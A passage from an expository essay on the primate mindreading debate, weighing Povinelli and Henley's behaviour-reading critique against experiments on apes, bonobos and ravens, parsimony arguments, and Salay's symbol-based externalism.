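Other critics complain that the first-order explanation is too flexible. In 2006 Tomasello and Josep Call wrote that sceptics could explain each experiment by some rule the apes had learned, but needed a different rule almost every time, often without evidence that the apes had had a chance to learn it. This gave the explanations "a very ad hoc feeling". Halina reports that Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers similarly argued in 2013 that sceptics "predict" a new finding only after somebody has discovered it, by proposing a rule to match.

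Povinelli and Henley answer that their explanation cannot be ad hoc, because it applies to every test of this kind, including those that nobody has yet devised. This is a good defence of the argument as a warning about what the tests can establish, since a warning doesn't have to predict what any chimpanzee will do. But it defends the first-order-only hypothesis poorly as an explanation of what chimpanzees have done, because a hypothesis that could fit success or failure equally well gives no reason to expect success and gains little support when chimpanzees succeed.

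Halina uses this difference to challenge the sceptics. If they accept the first-order-only hypothesis by default until an experiment excludes it, they will accept it for ever, because no experiment can exclude it. If they treat it as an ordinary hypothesis about apes, they have to say which expectations apes have and how the apes acquired them. It can then compete with the mindreading hypothesis, but the sceptics can no longer defend it just by pointing out that some rule would fit the results.

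Andrews thinks that the mindreading hypothesis is just as vague. Both are catch-all hypotheses that leave out the details needed to derive a prediction. "Chimpanzees understand seeing" does not specify whether they understand that people can see through coloured glass, or how often they will act on what they understand. Researchers can therefore explain away failures too, for instance by saying that a task was too unnatural. Povinelli and Henley raise a related objection to the claim that mindreading is more plausible because evidence for it keeps growing. They say that the accumulated results remain "utterly indeterminate" unless researchers have independent evidence of what first-order reasoning cannot do, or of what higher-order reasoning adds.

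### Counting the links

Even if each result has some first-order explanation, crediting chimpanzees with a single idea of seeing might explain all of them more simply. Halina defends this approach with John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, by which the only thing shared by all the situations that lead to an effect is probably its cause. Chimpanzees treat a competitor as unable to see food when she faces away, when her eyes are closed and when an opaque barrier is in front of her. These situations look different, but in all of them she cannot see the food. The philosopher Robert Lurz has suggested that they do share something observable, the lack of an unobstructed line from her eyes to the food. Sceptics can also propose that chimpanzees use a separate rule for each situation. Mill's method can exclude a single shared cue but not a list of rules, so Halina needs a reason to prefer one explanation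 to many.

In the 1990s, the psychologist Andrew Whiten described how an animal might use an *intervening variable*, a state that links several cues to several responses. Suppose four cues indicate that a competitor can see: her face is turned toward the animal, her eyes are open, the barrier is transparent, and she was present when the food arrived. Three responses depend on whether she can see: whether to approach the food, whether to hide, and whether to keep quiet. If each cue connects directly to each response, the animal needs 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all the cues feed into one shared state that guides all the responses, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7.

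| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 8 |

With two cues and two responses, a shared state requires as many links as direct connections do, plus the state itself. It has an advantage only when there are more cues and responses, so a single experiment with a few conditions can hardly ever favour it. The two arrangements also make different predictions about learning. With three responses, an animal with direct links has to learn three new links for each new cue, while an animal with a shared state has to learn only one. If the second animal learns that a new kind of screen blocks the view when it is deciding whether to approach food, it should also use the screen as a hiding place without further training.

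Povinelli and Vonk rejected this kind of argument, claiming in 2003 that psychologists gain no "explanatory power or economy of expression" by crediting chimpanzees with a theory of mind. They later argued that a mindreader has to represent all the same behaviour as a behaviour-reader, make the same inferences about it, and then make inferences about mental states as well. Povinelli and Henley likewise say a first-order explanation cannot be less parsimonious, since it has fewer variables. These objections go wrong because the mindreader does not need the twelve direct links in addition to its seven. Both animals have to represent all four cues, but the mindreader can reach every response through the shared state.

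Simon Fitzpatrick, in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, explains the disagreement by distinguishing several kinds of simplicity. Mindreading explanations are simpler in that they use one idea for many tasks, and some psychologists also call them simpler because they explain similar behaviour in humans and apes in the same way. Behaviour-reading explanations are simpler in that they credit the animal with fewer kinds of representation, and other psychologists call them simpler because they use the least sophisticated mental process that will do. Nobody can settle the dispute by appealing to simplicity without saying which kind matters and why it should make a hypothesis more likely to be true.

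Statisticians have an answer to the last question when simplicity means having fewer adjustable parameters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* explains that in 1973 Hirotugu Akaike showed how to use a model's fit to old data and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how accurately it will predict new data. The number of parameters matters because a model with many of them can fit accidents in the old data that will not recur. In one version of the formula, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives the data, minus the number of parameters. Suppose that each link above has one adjustable strength, and that the logarithm is −40 for the model with 12 direct links and −43 for the shared-state model with 7 links. The direct links fit better, but they score −40 − 12 = −52, while the shared state scores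 −43 − 7 = −50 and should predict better.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, applied this method to researchers' models of chimpanzees. Hayley Clatterbuck argued in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) that this doesn't answer Povinelli, but that applying it to chimpanzees' models of *one another* does. A chimpanzee that adjusts twelve separate links after a few encounters will be misled by accidents, such as a rival who once ignored some food because he was ill. A chimpanzee with a shared state pools what it learns from different situations and should predict better. It would therefore benefit from mindreading even if its observations were the same as a behaviour-reader's.

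This is a good reply to the claim that mindreading would be a useless extra step. It shows why natural selection might have favoured a shared state, but not that chimpanzees have one. The advantage shrinks with experience, because an animal with thousands of encounters can estimate twelve strengths accurately too. The argument also does not establish that the shared state is an idea of seeing. Andrews points out that a behaviour-reader could use Lurz's unobstructed line of gaze as its shared state. The behaviour-reader would then need the same seven links and get the same score.

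### Sober's two tasks

Sober also proposed an experiment, which Andrews describes, that would combine two tasks Alicia Melis and colleagues had given to chimpanzees separately. In one, a chimpanzee can steal food from a human through an opaque or a transparent tunnel, and in the other, through a silent or a noisy trapdoor. A chimpanzee that thinks about whether the human will notice has a single reason to prefer the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor. A behaviour-reader would have learned two unrelated facts, that theft tends to succeed outside the human's line of gaze and that it tends to succeed in silence.

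Sober proposed giving each chimpanzee both tasks close together and looking for a correlation between its choices. If the chimpanzee is a behaviour-reader, he expected the stimuli to *screen off* one choice from the other, meaning that once the experimenter knows which tunnels and trapdoors it faces, its choice of tunnel gives no further information about its choice of trapdoor. If it is a mindreader, thinking about what the human can see should make it more likely to think about what the human can hear, so the two choices should tend to go together.

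Suppose, for example, that on half of the days a chimpanzee is thinking about whether the human will notice it. On those days it has a 90% chance of choosing the opaque tunnel and a 90% chance of choosing the silent trapdoor, and on other days a 50% chance of each. Overall, it will choose the silent trapdoor 70% of the time, but it will do so on about 76% of the days when it chooses the opaque tunnel and only 57% of the days when it chooses the transparent one. The experimenter would look for this difference, because if the chimpanzee relied on two separate associations, the figure would be 70% in either case.

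The experiment would need many trials to detect such a difference, and a chimpanzee that chose correctly every time would show no correlation, since its choices would not vary. This would be a practical problem, because Melis and colleagues' chimpanzees overwhelmingly chose the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor. Nervousness or hunger could also produce a correlation, by making a chimpanzee more or less careful in both tasks.

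Andrews's deeper objection is that a behaviour-reader could connect the two tasks through the idea of *detection*. Detection need not be mental, since litmus paper detects acid. A behaviour-reading chimpanzee might have learned that it keeps its food when it is not detected, whether because it hid behind a rock or suppressed its usual food call. Its choices would then be correlated just like a mindreader's. Andrews argues that both animals would have had to learn the connection from the same experiences, so the mindreader has no advantage in learning it either.

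Litmus paper, however, does not act on what it detects. A concept of detection would be useful to the chimpanzee only if it represented detection as something that happens through a competitor's eyes or ears and changes what she does next. An animal with that concept would understand much of what seeing and hearing have in common. It would count as a mindreader by the weaker of the two standards that Andrews distinguishes, but not by the stronger. Sober's experiment could therefore provide evidence of a shared state, but researchers would still have to decide what that state represents.

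In his response to Andrews, Sober partly conceded the point. He had wanted two tasks that would look different to a behaviour-reader but alike to a mindreader, and he admitted that his might not be different enough, since both involve reaching for food in a chamber with a human in it. He still hoped that some pair of tasks would work. Povinelli and Henley present the concession as a lesson for everyone who proposes such experiments. It does illustrate their complaint about titration, because Sober had no measure of how different the tasks needed to be. But a problem with one pair of tasks is no reason to think that every pair would fail.

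Andrews also suggests looking for explanation instead of prediction. Povinelli and Vonk themselves held that people use ideas about mental states mainly to explain behaviour they could already predict. A test of whether animals look for explanations would fall outside the kind of experiment Povinelli criticises, but is hard to design for animals that cannot talk. A blog post, *Explaining without language*, describes how a person might give an explanation without words. A scout who has led a party to the wrong place takes them back to the landmark where he took a wrong turn and shows them, with gestures and sounds, that they should go another way. The post gives no example of an animal doing this, but notes that many animals recognise their own errors and that great apes sometimes communicate by pantomime.

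## Experiments on apes and birds examined by the argument

Whether first-order representations are enough to pass a test depends on what the animals could detect and what they had already learned, so a sceptic has to make the case separately for each experiment. Povinelli offers a seven-step method for doing this and encourages readers to try it on the studies they find most convincing. He says no experiment he has examined survives the seventh step.

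### The seven steps

1. List every cue, and every relation between cues, that the animal must keep track of to take part. Use neutral labels, such as "face turned towards the ape" rather than "person who can see the ape".
2. Look for unstated assumptions that already credit the animal with the mental state under test, and write them down.
3. Describe what the researchers measured in the same neutral terms.
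4. Do the same for the control conditions.
5. List where the animal could have met similar cues before, in training or in everyday life, and note any that its species may have evolved to learn easily.
6. Write the best possible argument from the cues to the conclusion that a higher-order state helped to produce the behaviour.
7. Delete every higher-order state from that argument. If what remains is still necessary and sufficient for the result, the higher-order states are unnecessary.

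Povinelli also asks whether researchers should have to publish such an analysis with their results, or file one before they begin. The early steps would be good practice whether or not his conclusion is right, since authors often say little about what their animals already knew. The last step is easier to dispute. It discards an experiment if first-order representations *could* have produced the result, even if they would rarely have done so. It also depends on the analyst's decision about which relations count as cues and which as mental states.

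### Seven chimpanzees and a rope

The chimpanzees that had begged from blindfolded caretakers in the 1990s were 19 or 20 years old by the time of the rope experiment, and had taken part in hundreds of studies. Povinelli and Henley gave each of the seven animals twelve trials with a hook, twelve with a looped rope and twelve with an untied one. They included the hook, a familiar tool, to check that the chimpanzees were willing to work. On rope trials, the chimpanzee found the rope hanging in its enclosure and handed it to the experimenter, who draped it around the peg on the block and hid in a booth. The chimpanzee then had 30 seconds from its first touch to pull in the food.

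A recording error lost one trial of each kind for a chimpanzee called Jadine. The animals solved all the other hook and loop trials. The untied rope was harder, because pulling one end usually dragged the other out of reach.

| Untied-rope trial | Animals that finished holding both ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 2 | 1 of 7 |
| 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 5 of 7 |
| 6 | 6 of 7 |

Povinelli and Henley conclude that five of the seven had mastered the untied rope by the fourth trial, though their trial-by-trial record shows that one of those five, Candy, pulled only one end on the fourth trial and another, Apollo, did the same on the fifth. Over the last six trials, the five ended up holding both ends 29 times out of 30. The other two, Megan and Mindy, did so 5 times out of 12. Mindy's record is also a reason not to read much into a first trial, since she grasped both ends immediately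 on her first attempt and then failed on six of the next seven.

Most of the chimpanzees came to grasp both lengths of the loop as well, although pulling one is enough to bring it in. Megan, whom Povinelli and Henley count among the slow learners, distinguished most clearly between the two ropes. From the fourth trial to the sixth, she pulled both ends of the untied rope but only one length of the loop. We might expect this of an animal that understood why the untied rope slipped off. But the others may have had a good reason to pull both lengths of the loop, since pulling one often failed to move the block at first.

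Povinelli and Henley think the chimpanzees could have done everything they did with the untied rope using only what they had observed: pulling one length leaves the block where it is, and pulling two moves it. Someone arguing for higher-order reasoning might say that to master the rope, a chimpanzee must notice that pulling one end moves the other end away. They might add that if it learns the solution in two or three attempts, it must have understood that the rope has to tighten around the peg, and so must have had an idea of the transfer of force. But without that idea, the chimpanzee would still have the same observations to act on.

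They know of no theory of how quickly each kind of mind should learn such a task, and without one, the speed of learning does not count against the chimpanzees. They argue that flawless performance from the first trial would not help either, because these chimpanzees had spent nearly twenty years handling ropes, strings, plastic chains and burlap sacks. They therefore say that no possible result would have shown higher-order reasoning.

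Povinelli and Henley extend the point to an experiment by Schrauf and Call (2011), in which great apes could pull up containers hanging from ropes. The apes tended to pull in the heavier containers, which held food, but did less well when a colour marked the right container. Povinelli and Henley agree that the apes were more sensitive to effort than to an arbitrary colour, but they attribute this to evolution and a lifetime of lifting things, not to an idea of weight.

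Their reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. If nobody knows how quickly an animal with or without an idea of force would learn the untied-rope problem, nobody can say which hypothesis makes fast learning more probable. The likelihood ratio is then unknown, which doesn't mean it is 1. Measuring how quickly chimpanzees learn other rope problems, matched for appearance and effort, could make the experiment more informative.

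### Food behind barriers

Researchers testing whether animals understand seeing have long tried to remove one cue after another. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one preferred food that the dominant one could not see. One piece of food lay in the open, and the other lay behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant animal. Some researchers thought this overturned the results of Povinelli's begging experiments. They suggested that chimpanzees might use their understanding of minds only when they compete.

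Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the finding and test other explanations in eight experiments. Their subordinate chimpanzees obtained more of the hidden food than of the visible food, but this would happen even if they had no idea what a rival could see, because the dominant animal takes the visible food and leaves the hidden piece behind. The subordinate's first choice is more informative, and Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli consistently failed to find that subordinates preferred to approach the hidden food first. Even animals that tended to do so did not distinguish between barriers that blocked the rival's view and barriers that did not.

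The two teams measured this first choice differently. Hare's team had no video recordings, so the experimenters discussed which way the subordinate seemed to be heading when it was about halfway to the food and agreed on an answer. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli counted reaching for or touching the food, because their chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece on the way to the rival's door. A chimpanzee could head towards one piece and touch another, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other as directly as they seem to. However, Povinelli reports that Hare's team also had difficulty repeating its key result. By 2007 its members had spent much effort working out how far apart two bananas had to be to produce a reliable effect.

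Even a perfect replication would leave a first-order explanation possible. The subordinate might have learned that dominant animals take food when nothing stands between the food and their faces. To test this explanation, an experimenter has to separate seeing an object from having an unobstructed line between the face and the object.

### A face in a mirror

In *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (2018), Robert Lurz and colleagues tried to find out whether chimpanzees respond to being seen or to a direct line of gaze. They counted how often chimpanzees begged from a person sitting just out of reach. In one condition, the person faced away but looked back at the chimpanzee in a mirror. In another, a photograph of the person's face replaced the mirror. In the third, the person looked back over one shoulder. The chimpanzees begged more in the mirror and shoulder conditions than in the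 photograph condition, and Lurz and colleagues concluded that they were responding to being seen.

Povinelli objects that the mirror and the backward look both showed the chimpanzee a lifelike, three-dimensional face turned towards it. A photograph is less lifelike and would draw fewer gestures for that reason alone, as would a cardboard cut-out of a person. Lurz and colleagues had argued that these chimpanzees had no reason to treat a mirrored gaze like a direct one, because nobody had ever fed them while watching them in a mirror. But a chimpanzee that simply begs from lifelike faces would not need that experience to beg from a face in a mirror.

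This objection is hard to avoid with mirrors. If the chimpanzee can see the person's open eyes in the mirror, the person can generally see the chimpanzee too, so seeing a lifelike face and being seen occur together. A live video of the person's face, on a screen without a camera, would separate them. Povinelli predicts that if experimenters make the picture increasingly lifelike, the chimpanzees will eventually beg from it just as often. If they begged less from a convincing video before they had time to learn that the face never responded, his explanation would fail this test.

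### A screen that looks solid from a distance

Another approach keeps everything the animal sees during the test the same and changes only its earlier experience. Psychologists usually call this the goggles test, and Povinelli and Vonk's two buckets were one version of it. It has worked with young children. Karg (2015) describes an experiment in which infants who had worn an opaque blindfold were less likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult than infants who had worn a trick blindfold they could see through.

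Experiments with chimpanzees have had mixed results. Chimpanzees did not beg more from a person, or follow the person's gaze more, when the person's visor or mask was see-through than when it was opaque. But Karg and three colleagues found that chimpanzees competing for food preferred to steal it from behind an opaque screen rather than from behind an identical-looking one they had previously seen through.

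Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined the goggles test with a test of false belief. They tested 47 apes: 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape objects beside and then behind a white cloth screen. For 24 apes the screen was a mesh they could see through up close, and for the other 23 it was opaque. The two screens looked alike from a distance.

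The next day, after a short reminder of what the screen was like, every ape watched the same video. A man sees a character in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the screen. The character moves the object to the second box, then takes it away. The man comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds, without favouring either. If the apes think he could see through the screen, they should expect him to know that the object is gone. If they think he could not, they should expect him to search the first box.

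An eye tracker recorded where the apes looked during the reach. Kano and colleagues scored each ape by subtracting its looking time at the second box from its looking time at the first, then dividing by the total for both. An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Seventeen apes looked at neither box, which left thirty with scores.

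| Measure | Result | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| First look, opaque compared with see-through | No clear difference | 0.46 |
| Looking-time score, opaque compared with see-through | Higher in the opaque group | 0.033 |
| Looking-time score, opaque group (13 apes) | Biased towards the first box | 0.019 |
| Looking-time score, see-through group (17 apes) | No clear bias | 0.42 |

If the apes' earlier experience had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (P = 0.033). This is fairly weak evidence from a small sample, and only one of the two measures showed the effect. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one P-value falling below 0.05 by luck would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. They are related, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The result gains some support from the looking bias in the opaque group, which matched one that the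 same researchers had found with apes before. However, other psychologists have had trouble repeating this version of the false-belief test with people.

### What remains when we delete "seeing"

Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, applied the seven-step method to this experiment. They reconstructed the reasoning that Kano and colleagues seem to attribute to apes that had experienced the see-through screen. In the table below, "leaves the line clear" replaces their phrase "no geometric occlusion".

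| Step in the ape's reasoning | After deletion |
|---|---|
| When objects pass behind the screen, the line between them and things in front stays clear | Kept |
| So the screen leaves the line clear | Kept |
| So the screen is see-through | Deleted |
| The screen is now over there | Kept |
| The man is behind it | Kept |
| I cannot see him | Deleted |
| The screen leaves the line clear between the man and things on the other side | Kept |
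| So he can see where the object went | Deleted |
| So he will go to the last place where someone put the object | Kept |
| He will do so because he saw it put there | Deleted |

Henley and Povinelli conclude that the remaining steps are enough to produce the right looks. As written, however, the steps produce a bias toward the second box in the see-through group, because that was the last place anyone put the object. Kano and colleagues predicted no bias in that group, because the man would have seen the object leave, and they found none. Henley and Povinelli add that the same analysis applies to the opaque group with the necessary substitutions, but they don't work it out for that group, which is the one that showed a bias.

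The explanation can be repaired by supposing that the ape expects people to search for an object where it was when they last had a clear line to it, unless they also had a clear line to its removal. This predicts a bias towards the first box in the opaque group and no bias in the see-through group. But the ape now has to remember where the object was when this particular man last had a clear line to it, even though the object has since moved. Butterfill and Apperly call a state of this kind "registration" and make it part of their minimal theory of mind. Kano and colleagues accept that their apes may have had no more than this. To find out, they suggest testing whether apes can anticipate the actions of someone who is mistaken about which object is present, not just about where it is.

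The repaired explanation also depends on what "geometric occlusion" means. If we take the phrase literally, it does not distinguish the two groups, because in both cases a sheet of cloth stood between the man's face and both boxes. The groups differed in whether someone standing close to the cloth could see through it.

Henley and Povinelli support their reading with an imaginary experiment. An ape learns that an empty frame never blocks the line to a banana. The experimenter then turns the frame edge-on, and a man stands on one side of it with the banana on the other. They rightly say the ape would not need an idea of seeing to know that nothing lies between the man and the banana. But nothing blocks the man's hand either, so the ape could rely on what it knows about reaching. The mesh screen would block his hand but not his view. To predict how he will behave, the ape has to group mesh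 with empty frames rather than with opaque cloth, based on what someone can see through.

A defender of the first-order explanation could reply that the ape still needs only its own observations. It has watched objects stay visible behind one cloth or disappear behind the other. It has also had years in a zoo or research centre to learn how people behave behind windows and walls. It could treat the mesh as a kind of window and expect the man to act like other people behind windows. Kano and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that the apes learned what the screen lets an onlooker do and used this to work out whether the man had an open line of sight.

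This explanation is a coherent rival to mindreading, but it requires the ape to do more than detect relations directly. During the video, the man is behind the screen, which looks solid, so the ape has to work out his relation to the boxes from how things looked to the ape itself, earlier and from a different position. An internal state that does this fairly closely tracks what other people can see. It would meet Penn and Povinelli's lenient standard for representing seeing, but perhaps not the stronger one of representing it *as* mental. Henley and Povinelli's explanation therefore leaves out the man's inner experience but keeps most of what seeing allows him to do.

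They also say that Kano and colleagues need the step about the man's clear line, because without it the ape would have no reason to think he can see through the screen. But an ape might reason directly from "I could see things through that cloth" to "he can see things through it". If every reference to seeing were deleted from that ape's reasoning, nothing would connect its own experience with what the man will do.

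The experiment counts against the simplest first-order explanations. The man's movements were identical for both groups, and the apes had never watched anyone else use the screens. A rule based only on his movements and the screen's appearance in the video would predict the same looks from every ape. If the difference between the groups is real, the apes must have used what they had learned from their own experience with the screen.

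### Ravens, breadsticks and projecting one's own experience

Evidence from birds raises the same problem. In 2016, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner reported an experiment on ravens that had learned to look through a peephole. The ravens later guarded their hidden food when they heard other ravens behind the open peephole, but not when they heard the same sounds with the peephole closed. The sounds were recordings, so there was no competitor whose face or eyes the ravens could have followed.

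*Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind* (Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues, 2020) applies the seven steps to this experiment. A simple first-order explanation is that a raven that has used an open peephole to find food might connect open peepholes with theft, and the calls of other ravens with competition for food. But to guard its own food, the raven has to use what it learned as a thief to make a prediction about another bird. As with the apes and the screen, the disagreement is over what has to happen in the animal's mind for it to make that prediction.

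An animal can also draw on its own experience without understanding how another individual sees things. In *Differing views* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2016), chimpanzees competed for two breadsticks of the same length. The experimenters fixed the sticks to an upright board so that the competitor, on the other side, saw more of one than of the other. The competitor chose first, out of the chimpanzee's sight. A chimpanzee that understood the competitor's mistaken view should avoid the stick that had looked longer to the competitor, because the competitor had probably taken it.

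Sixteen chimpanzees chose the longer-looking stick less often after a competitor had chosen than when they were alone, an apparent success. But when alone they had preferred that stick, although they could see that both were the same length, so they might simply have expected the competitor to share their preference. Karg and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which the chimpanzees had no preference when alone. They also chose at random after the competitor had chosen, and the researchers concluded that in the first experiment the chimpanzees had attributed their own preference to the competitor.

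The follow-up separated two explanations that had both predicted the first result, and it counted against the more sophisticated one. Control conditions can therefore change the odds between particular hypotheses even though they cannot remove every cue. The follow-up does not show that the chimpanzees thought of their rival as *wanting* anything, because they may only have expected the rival to take what they would have taken.

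### Bonobos with an ignorant partner

In most of these experiments the animal predicts what someone will do, but Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether apes would act to make up for what a partner did not know. Catherine Crockford and colleagues had found in 2012 that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when nearby group members were unaware of it, but the callers might have been responding to the others' behavior or to their own alarm.

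Townrow and Krupenye worked with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each sat across a table from a human partner while a second person hid food under one of three cups. In practice trials, the partner watched the hiding and then always turned over the right cup, and the bonobo got the food. In test trials, a barrier stood in front of the partner during the hiding. The barrier either was opaque or had a window he could watch through. The second person then removed the barrier, and the partner looked over the cups for ten seconds and asked aloud where the food was.

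Each bonobo had 24 trials with a partner who had seen the food being hidden and 24 with one who had not. The bonobos pointed more often and sooner when the partner had not seen it. The odds of pointing with a knowledgeable partner were 0.29 times the odds with an ignorant one (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). At that ratio, a bonobo that pointed on 80% of trials with an ignorant partner would point on about 54% with a knowledgeable one. In a further test, one bonobo, Nyota, pointed more when an ignorant partner was present than when nobody was, so he was not just reaching for the food.

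In a report by Michigan Public (2025), Crockford called the experiment a valuable contribution, but noted that the effect appeared in "at least two of three bonobos" and hoped to see it repeated with more animals. Tauzin was less impressed in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, pointing to experiments with considerably larger samples and suggesting that only humans may adapt their communication to what others know. Townrow and Krupenye think apes can do so if they already point well and have learned that an informed partner will help them.

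Povinelli's argument still applies to this experiment. During the practice trials, the bonobos could have learned that the partner turns over the right cup without help when his face is in view during the hiding. If they pointed whenever his face was not in view, they would behave as these bonobos did. Townrow and Krupenye acknowledge that a mindreader and a behaviour-reader could both have used the one social cue that differed between the conditions, the partner's attention to the hiding. The same objection applies to the 2026 experiments in which people combined pointing with calls and food grunts, because a chimpanzee could follow a point more readily when it hears sounds that usually go with food.

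Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise a different doubt. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner bangs on the window and points at the key, without any idea what the stranger knows. The bonobos could have pointed in the same way. They may have recognised when the partner was aware of the food's location, but had no view about his state of mind when he wasn't.

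| Hypothesis | When the partner watched the hiding | When he did not |
|---|---|---|
| The bonobo represents ignorance | He knows, so there is little need to point | He does not know and may guess or look for clues, so it points |
| The bonobo represents only awareness | He is aware, so there is little need to point | It has no expectation about him, so it points |
| The bonobo has first-order representations only | His face was in view, and food usually follows | That cue is missing, so it points |

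Townrow and Krupenye reject the second hypothesis partly because the bonobos seldom pointed in the practice trials. They reason that if the bonobos pointed by default and held back only when they noticed that the partner was aware, they should have pointed more often in those trials. But the partner had watched the hiding in the practice trials too, so a bonobo that held back for aware partners would also have pointed rarely.

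Royka and Santos propose looking for expectations that an animal would have only if it had the idea of ignorance. A bonobo that understands that someone is ignorant should expect that person to search for information, and should be surprised if the person goes straight to food hidden in one of fifty places. A guess would succeed only one time in fifty there, compared with one time in three with the three cups. A bonobo with no view about what the person knew would have no reason to be surprised in either case.

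Surprise at the lucky guess would therefore favour the first hypothesis over the second. A sceptic could still say that the bonobo had only learned that people who did not see food being hidden rarely go straight to it, but would then need evidence that the bonobo had often watched people search for things they had not seen hidden.

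## Whether higher-order behaviour needs higher-order representations at all

Povinelli objects that first-order representations could have produced the results of experiments on animals. Salay makes the same objection about people. People compare relations, do algebra and discuss what others believe, but she argues that words and other symbols make this possible, and that nothing in people's heads has to represent a relation between relations.

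### Solving hard problems with symbols

Salay calls her view externalism. Few people can multiply two large numbers in their heads, but a child can do it on paper. The written digits record the intermediate results, so at each step the child only has to respond to the marks in front of her. Salay thinks words help with reasoning in general in the same way. A word stands in for a relation that is too abstract to perceive, and people respond to the word instead. The second-order capacity therefore belongs to the person together with her symbols.

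Salay gives the example of a girl, Sally, who learns the relation "living in". Sally knows her own home, and as she and her mother look at pictures of birds in nests and bears in caves, she comes to respond to the nests and caves partly as she responds to home. Later she learns the words "live in", which give her one concrete thing to think about. According to Salay, Sally has not gained an inner concept of living in something. If Salay is right, a child could see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse without the special kind of representation that Penn and colleagues think this requires.

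Salay accepts that people also work things out silently, but thinks they can do so only because they first learned to use signs in public. Following Wittgenstein, she argues that once an experience of an apple is over, it is no longer there to compare with the next one, so something lasting, such as the word "apple", has to connect the two.

### The case against Povinelli and Henley

Salay accuses Povinelli and Henley of a double standard. They doubt animals' successes, but they assume that humans have higher-order representations and want to use human behaviour as the benchmark. She replies that people could also have learned to use tools without such representations. Penn and colleagues cite children who see analogies by the age of two to five, but those children grew up surrounded by language.

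She also thinks Povinelli and Henley confuse what a system does with how it does it, the same mistake they find in their colleagues' work. People often behave like systems that combine symbols by rules, for instance when they read an article. Povinelli and Henley infer that the brain contains representations organised in the same way. But people who have learned to use public symbols might behave this way even if their brains contained no such representations.

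Both criticisms are fair against an argument from behaviour alone. But Salay also claims that "no animal, not even humans" has second-order capacities by biological endowment, although her argument shows only that people may not need them. She grants that capacities peculiar to humans very probably explain part of the difference between human and animal language. She does not say what these are, and they could include second-order capacities.

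She denies that higher-order representations entail first-order ones. In her view, higher-order representations are originally public symbols outside the head, and perception is an interaction with an object that doesn't involve building an inner representation of it. Someone could therefore use a higher-order representation without having a first-order one in their head.

Even so, the dependence that matters to experimenters remains, though it is now between abilities instead of inner representations. Someone who reasons with the word "heavier" has to recognise the word, and Salay herself says that symbols turn second-order tasks into first-order ones. If she is right, anyone who solves a second-order problem can solve the first-order problem that replaced it. The reverse doesn't follow, because many animals that can solve first-order problems have no symbols to help them with harder ones.

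### Chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different"

Salay's main evidence from animals is an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), reported in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*. They tested whether chimpanzees could match identical pairs with identical pairs and mixed pairs with mixed pairs. Until then, only chimpanzees with language training had passed this test. Three of the animals had no such training but had learned to choose a heart-shaped token when they saw two like objects and a diagonal bar when they saw two unlike ones. A fourth was Sarah, the chimpanzee Premack and Woodruff had studied, who had learned to use strings of symbols.

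*Perception and Judgment of Abstract Same-Different Relations by Monkeys, Apes and Children* (Thompson, Rattermann and Oden, 2001) gives the scores, including one for a fifth chimpanzee that had neither kind of training. Guessing would produce a score of 50%.

| Training | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Strings of symbols (Sarah) | 81.2% |
| Tokens for "same" and "different" (three chimpanzees) | 91%, 81% and 84% |
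| Neither (one chimpanzee) | 53% |

Sarah and the token-trained animals did well from the first set of objects. The experimenters rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so the chimpanzees could not have learned the answers from the rewards. The comparison within this experiment depends on a single animal without token training, but four infant chimpanzees in an earlier study had also failed, despite extensive training.

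The tokens may have helped by making the chimpanzee think of the heart when it saw AA or BB, and of the bar when it saw CD. It could then match AA to BB by matching heart to heart, which is no harder than matching two identical cups. Salay concludes that the chimpanzees gained no inner understanding of an abstract relation. Thompson, Rattermann and Oden accept much the same mechanism, but they think the tokens let the chimpanzees make explicit judgements about relations they already perceived.

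In another test, the infant chimpanzees that had failed to match relations each handled a pair of objects fixed to a board, and then a new pair. They spent less time on the new pair if its relation, sameness or difference, matched that of the first. Seven-month-old human babies likewise looked longer at a pair with an unfamiliar relation. These results count against Salay's claim that recognising relations between objects takes a lot of experience with symbols. They also make it doubtful that only an external sign can connect a past experience with a present one, though she could reply that the infants' responses changed without their comparing anything.

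The tokens were absent during the matching test. Thompson and colleagues proposed that the pairs of objects called up inner representations of the tokens. Salay can accept this, since she allows for signs used in imagination. But the experiment then supports a claim about how the chimpanzees acquired the ability, because they no longer needed the external tokens to use it by the time of the test.

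Penn and colleagues think that comparing how varied the displays are would be enough to produce such results, with or without tokens, as with the baboons. According to Salay, they also object that nobody has shown symbol-trained animals to be better at reasoning about hidden causes or mental states. She answers that externalism predicts an improvement only where the animal has symbols relevant to the problem. This is reasonable, because a token for "same" doesn't help an animal work out what a caretaker can see.

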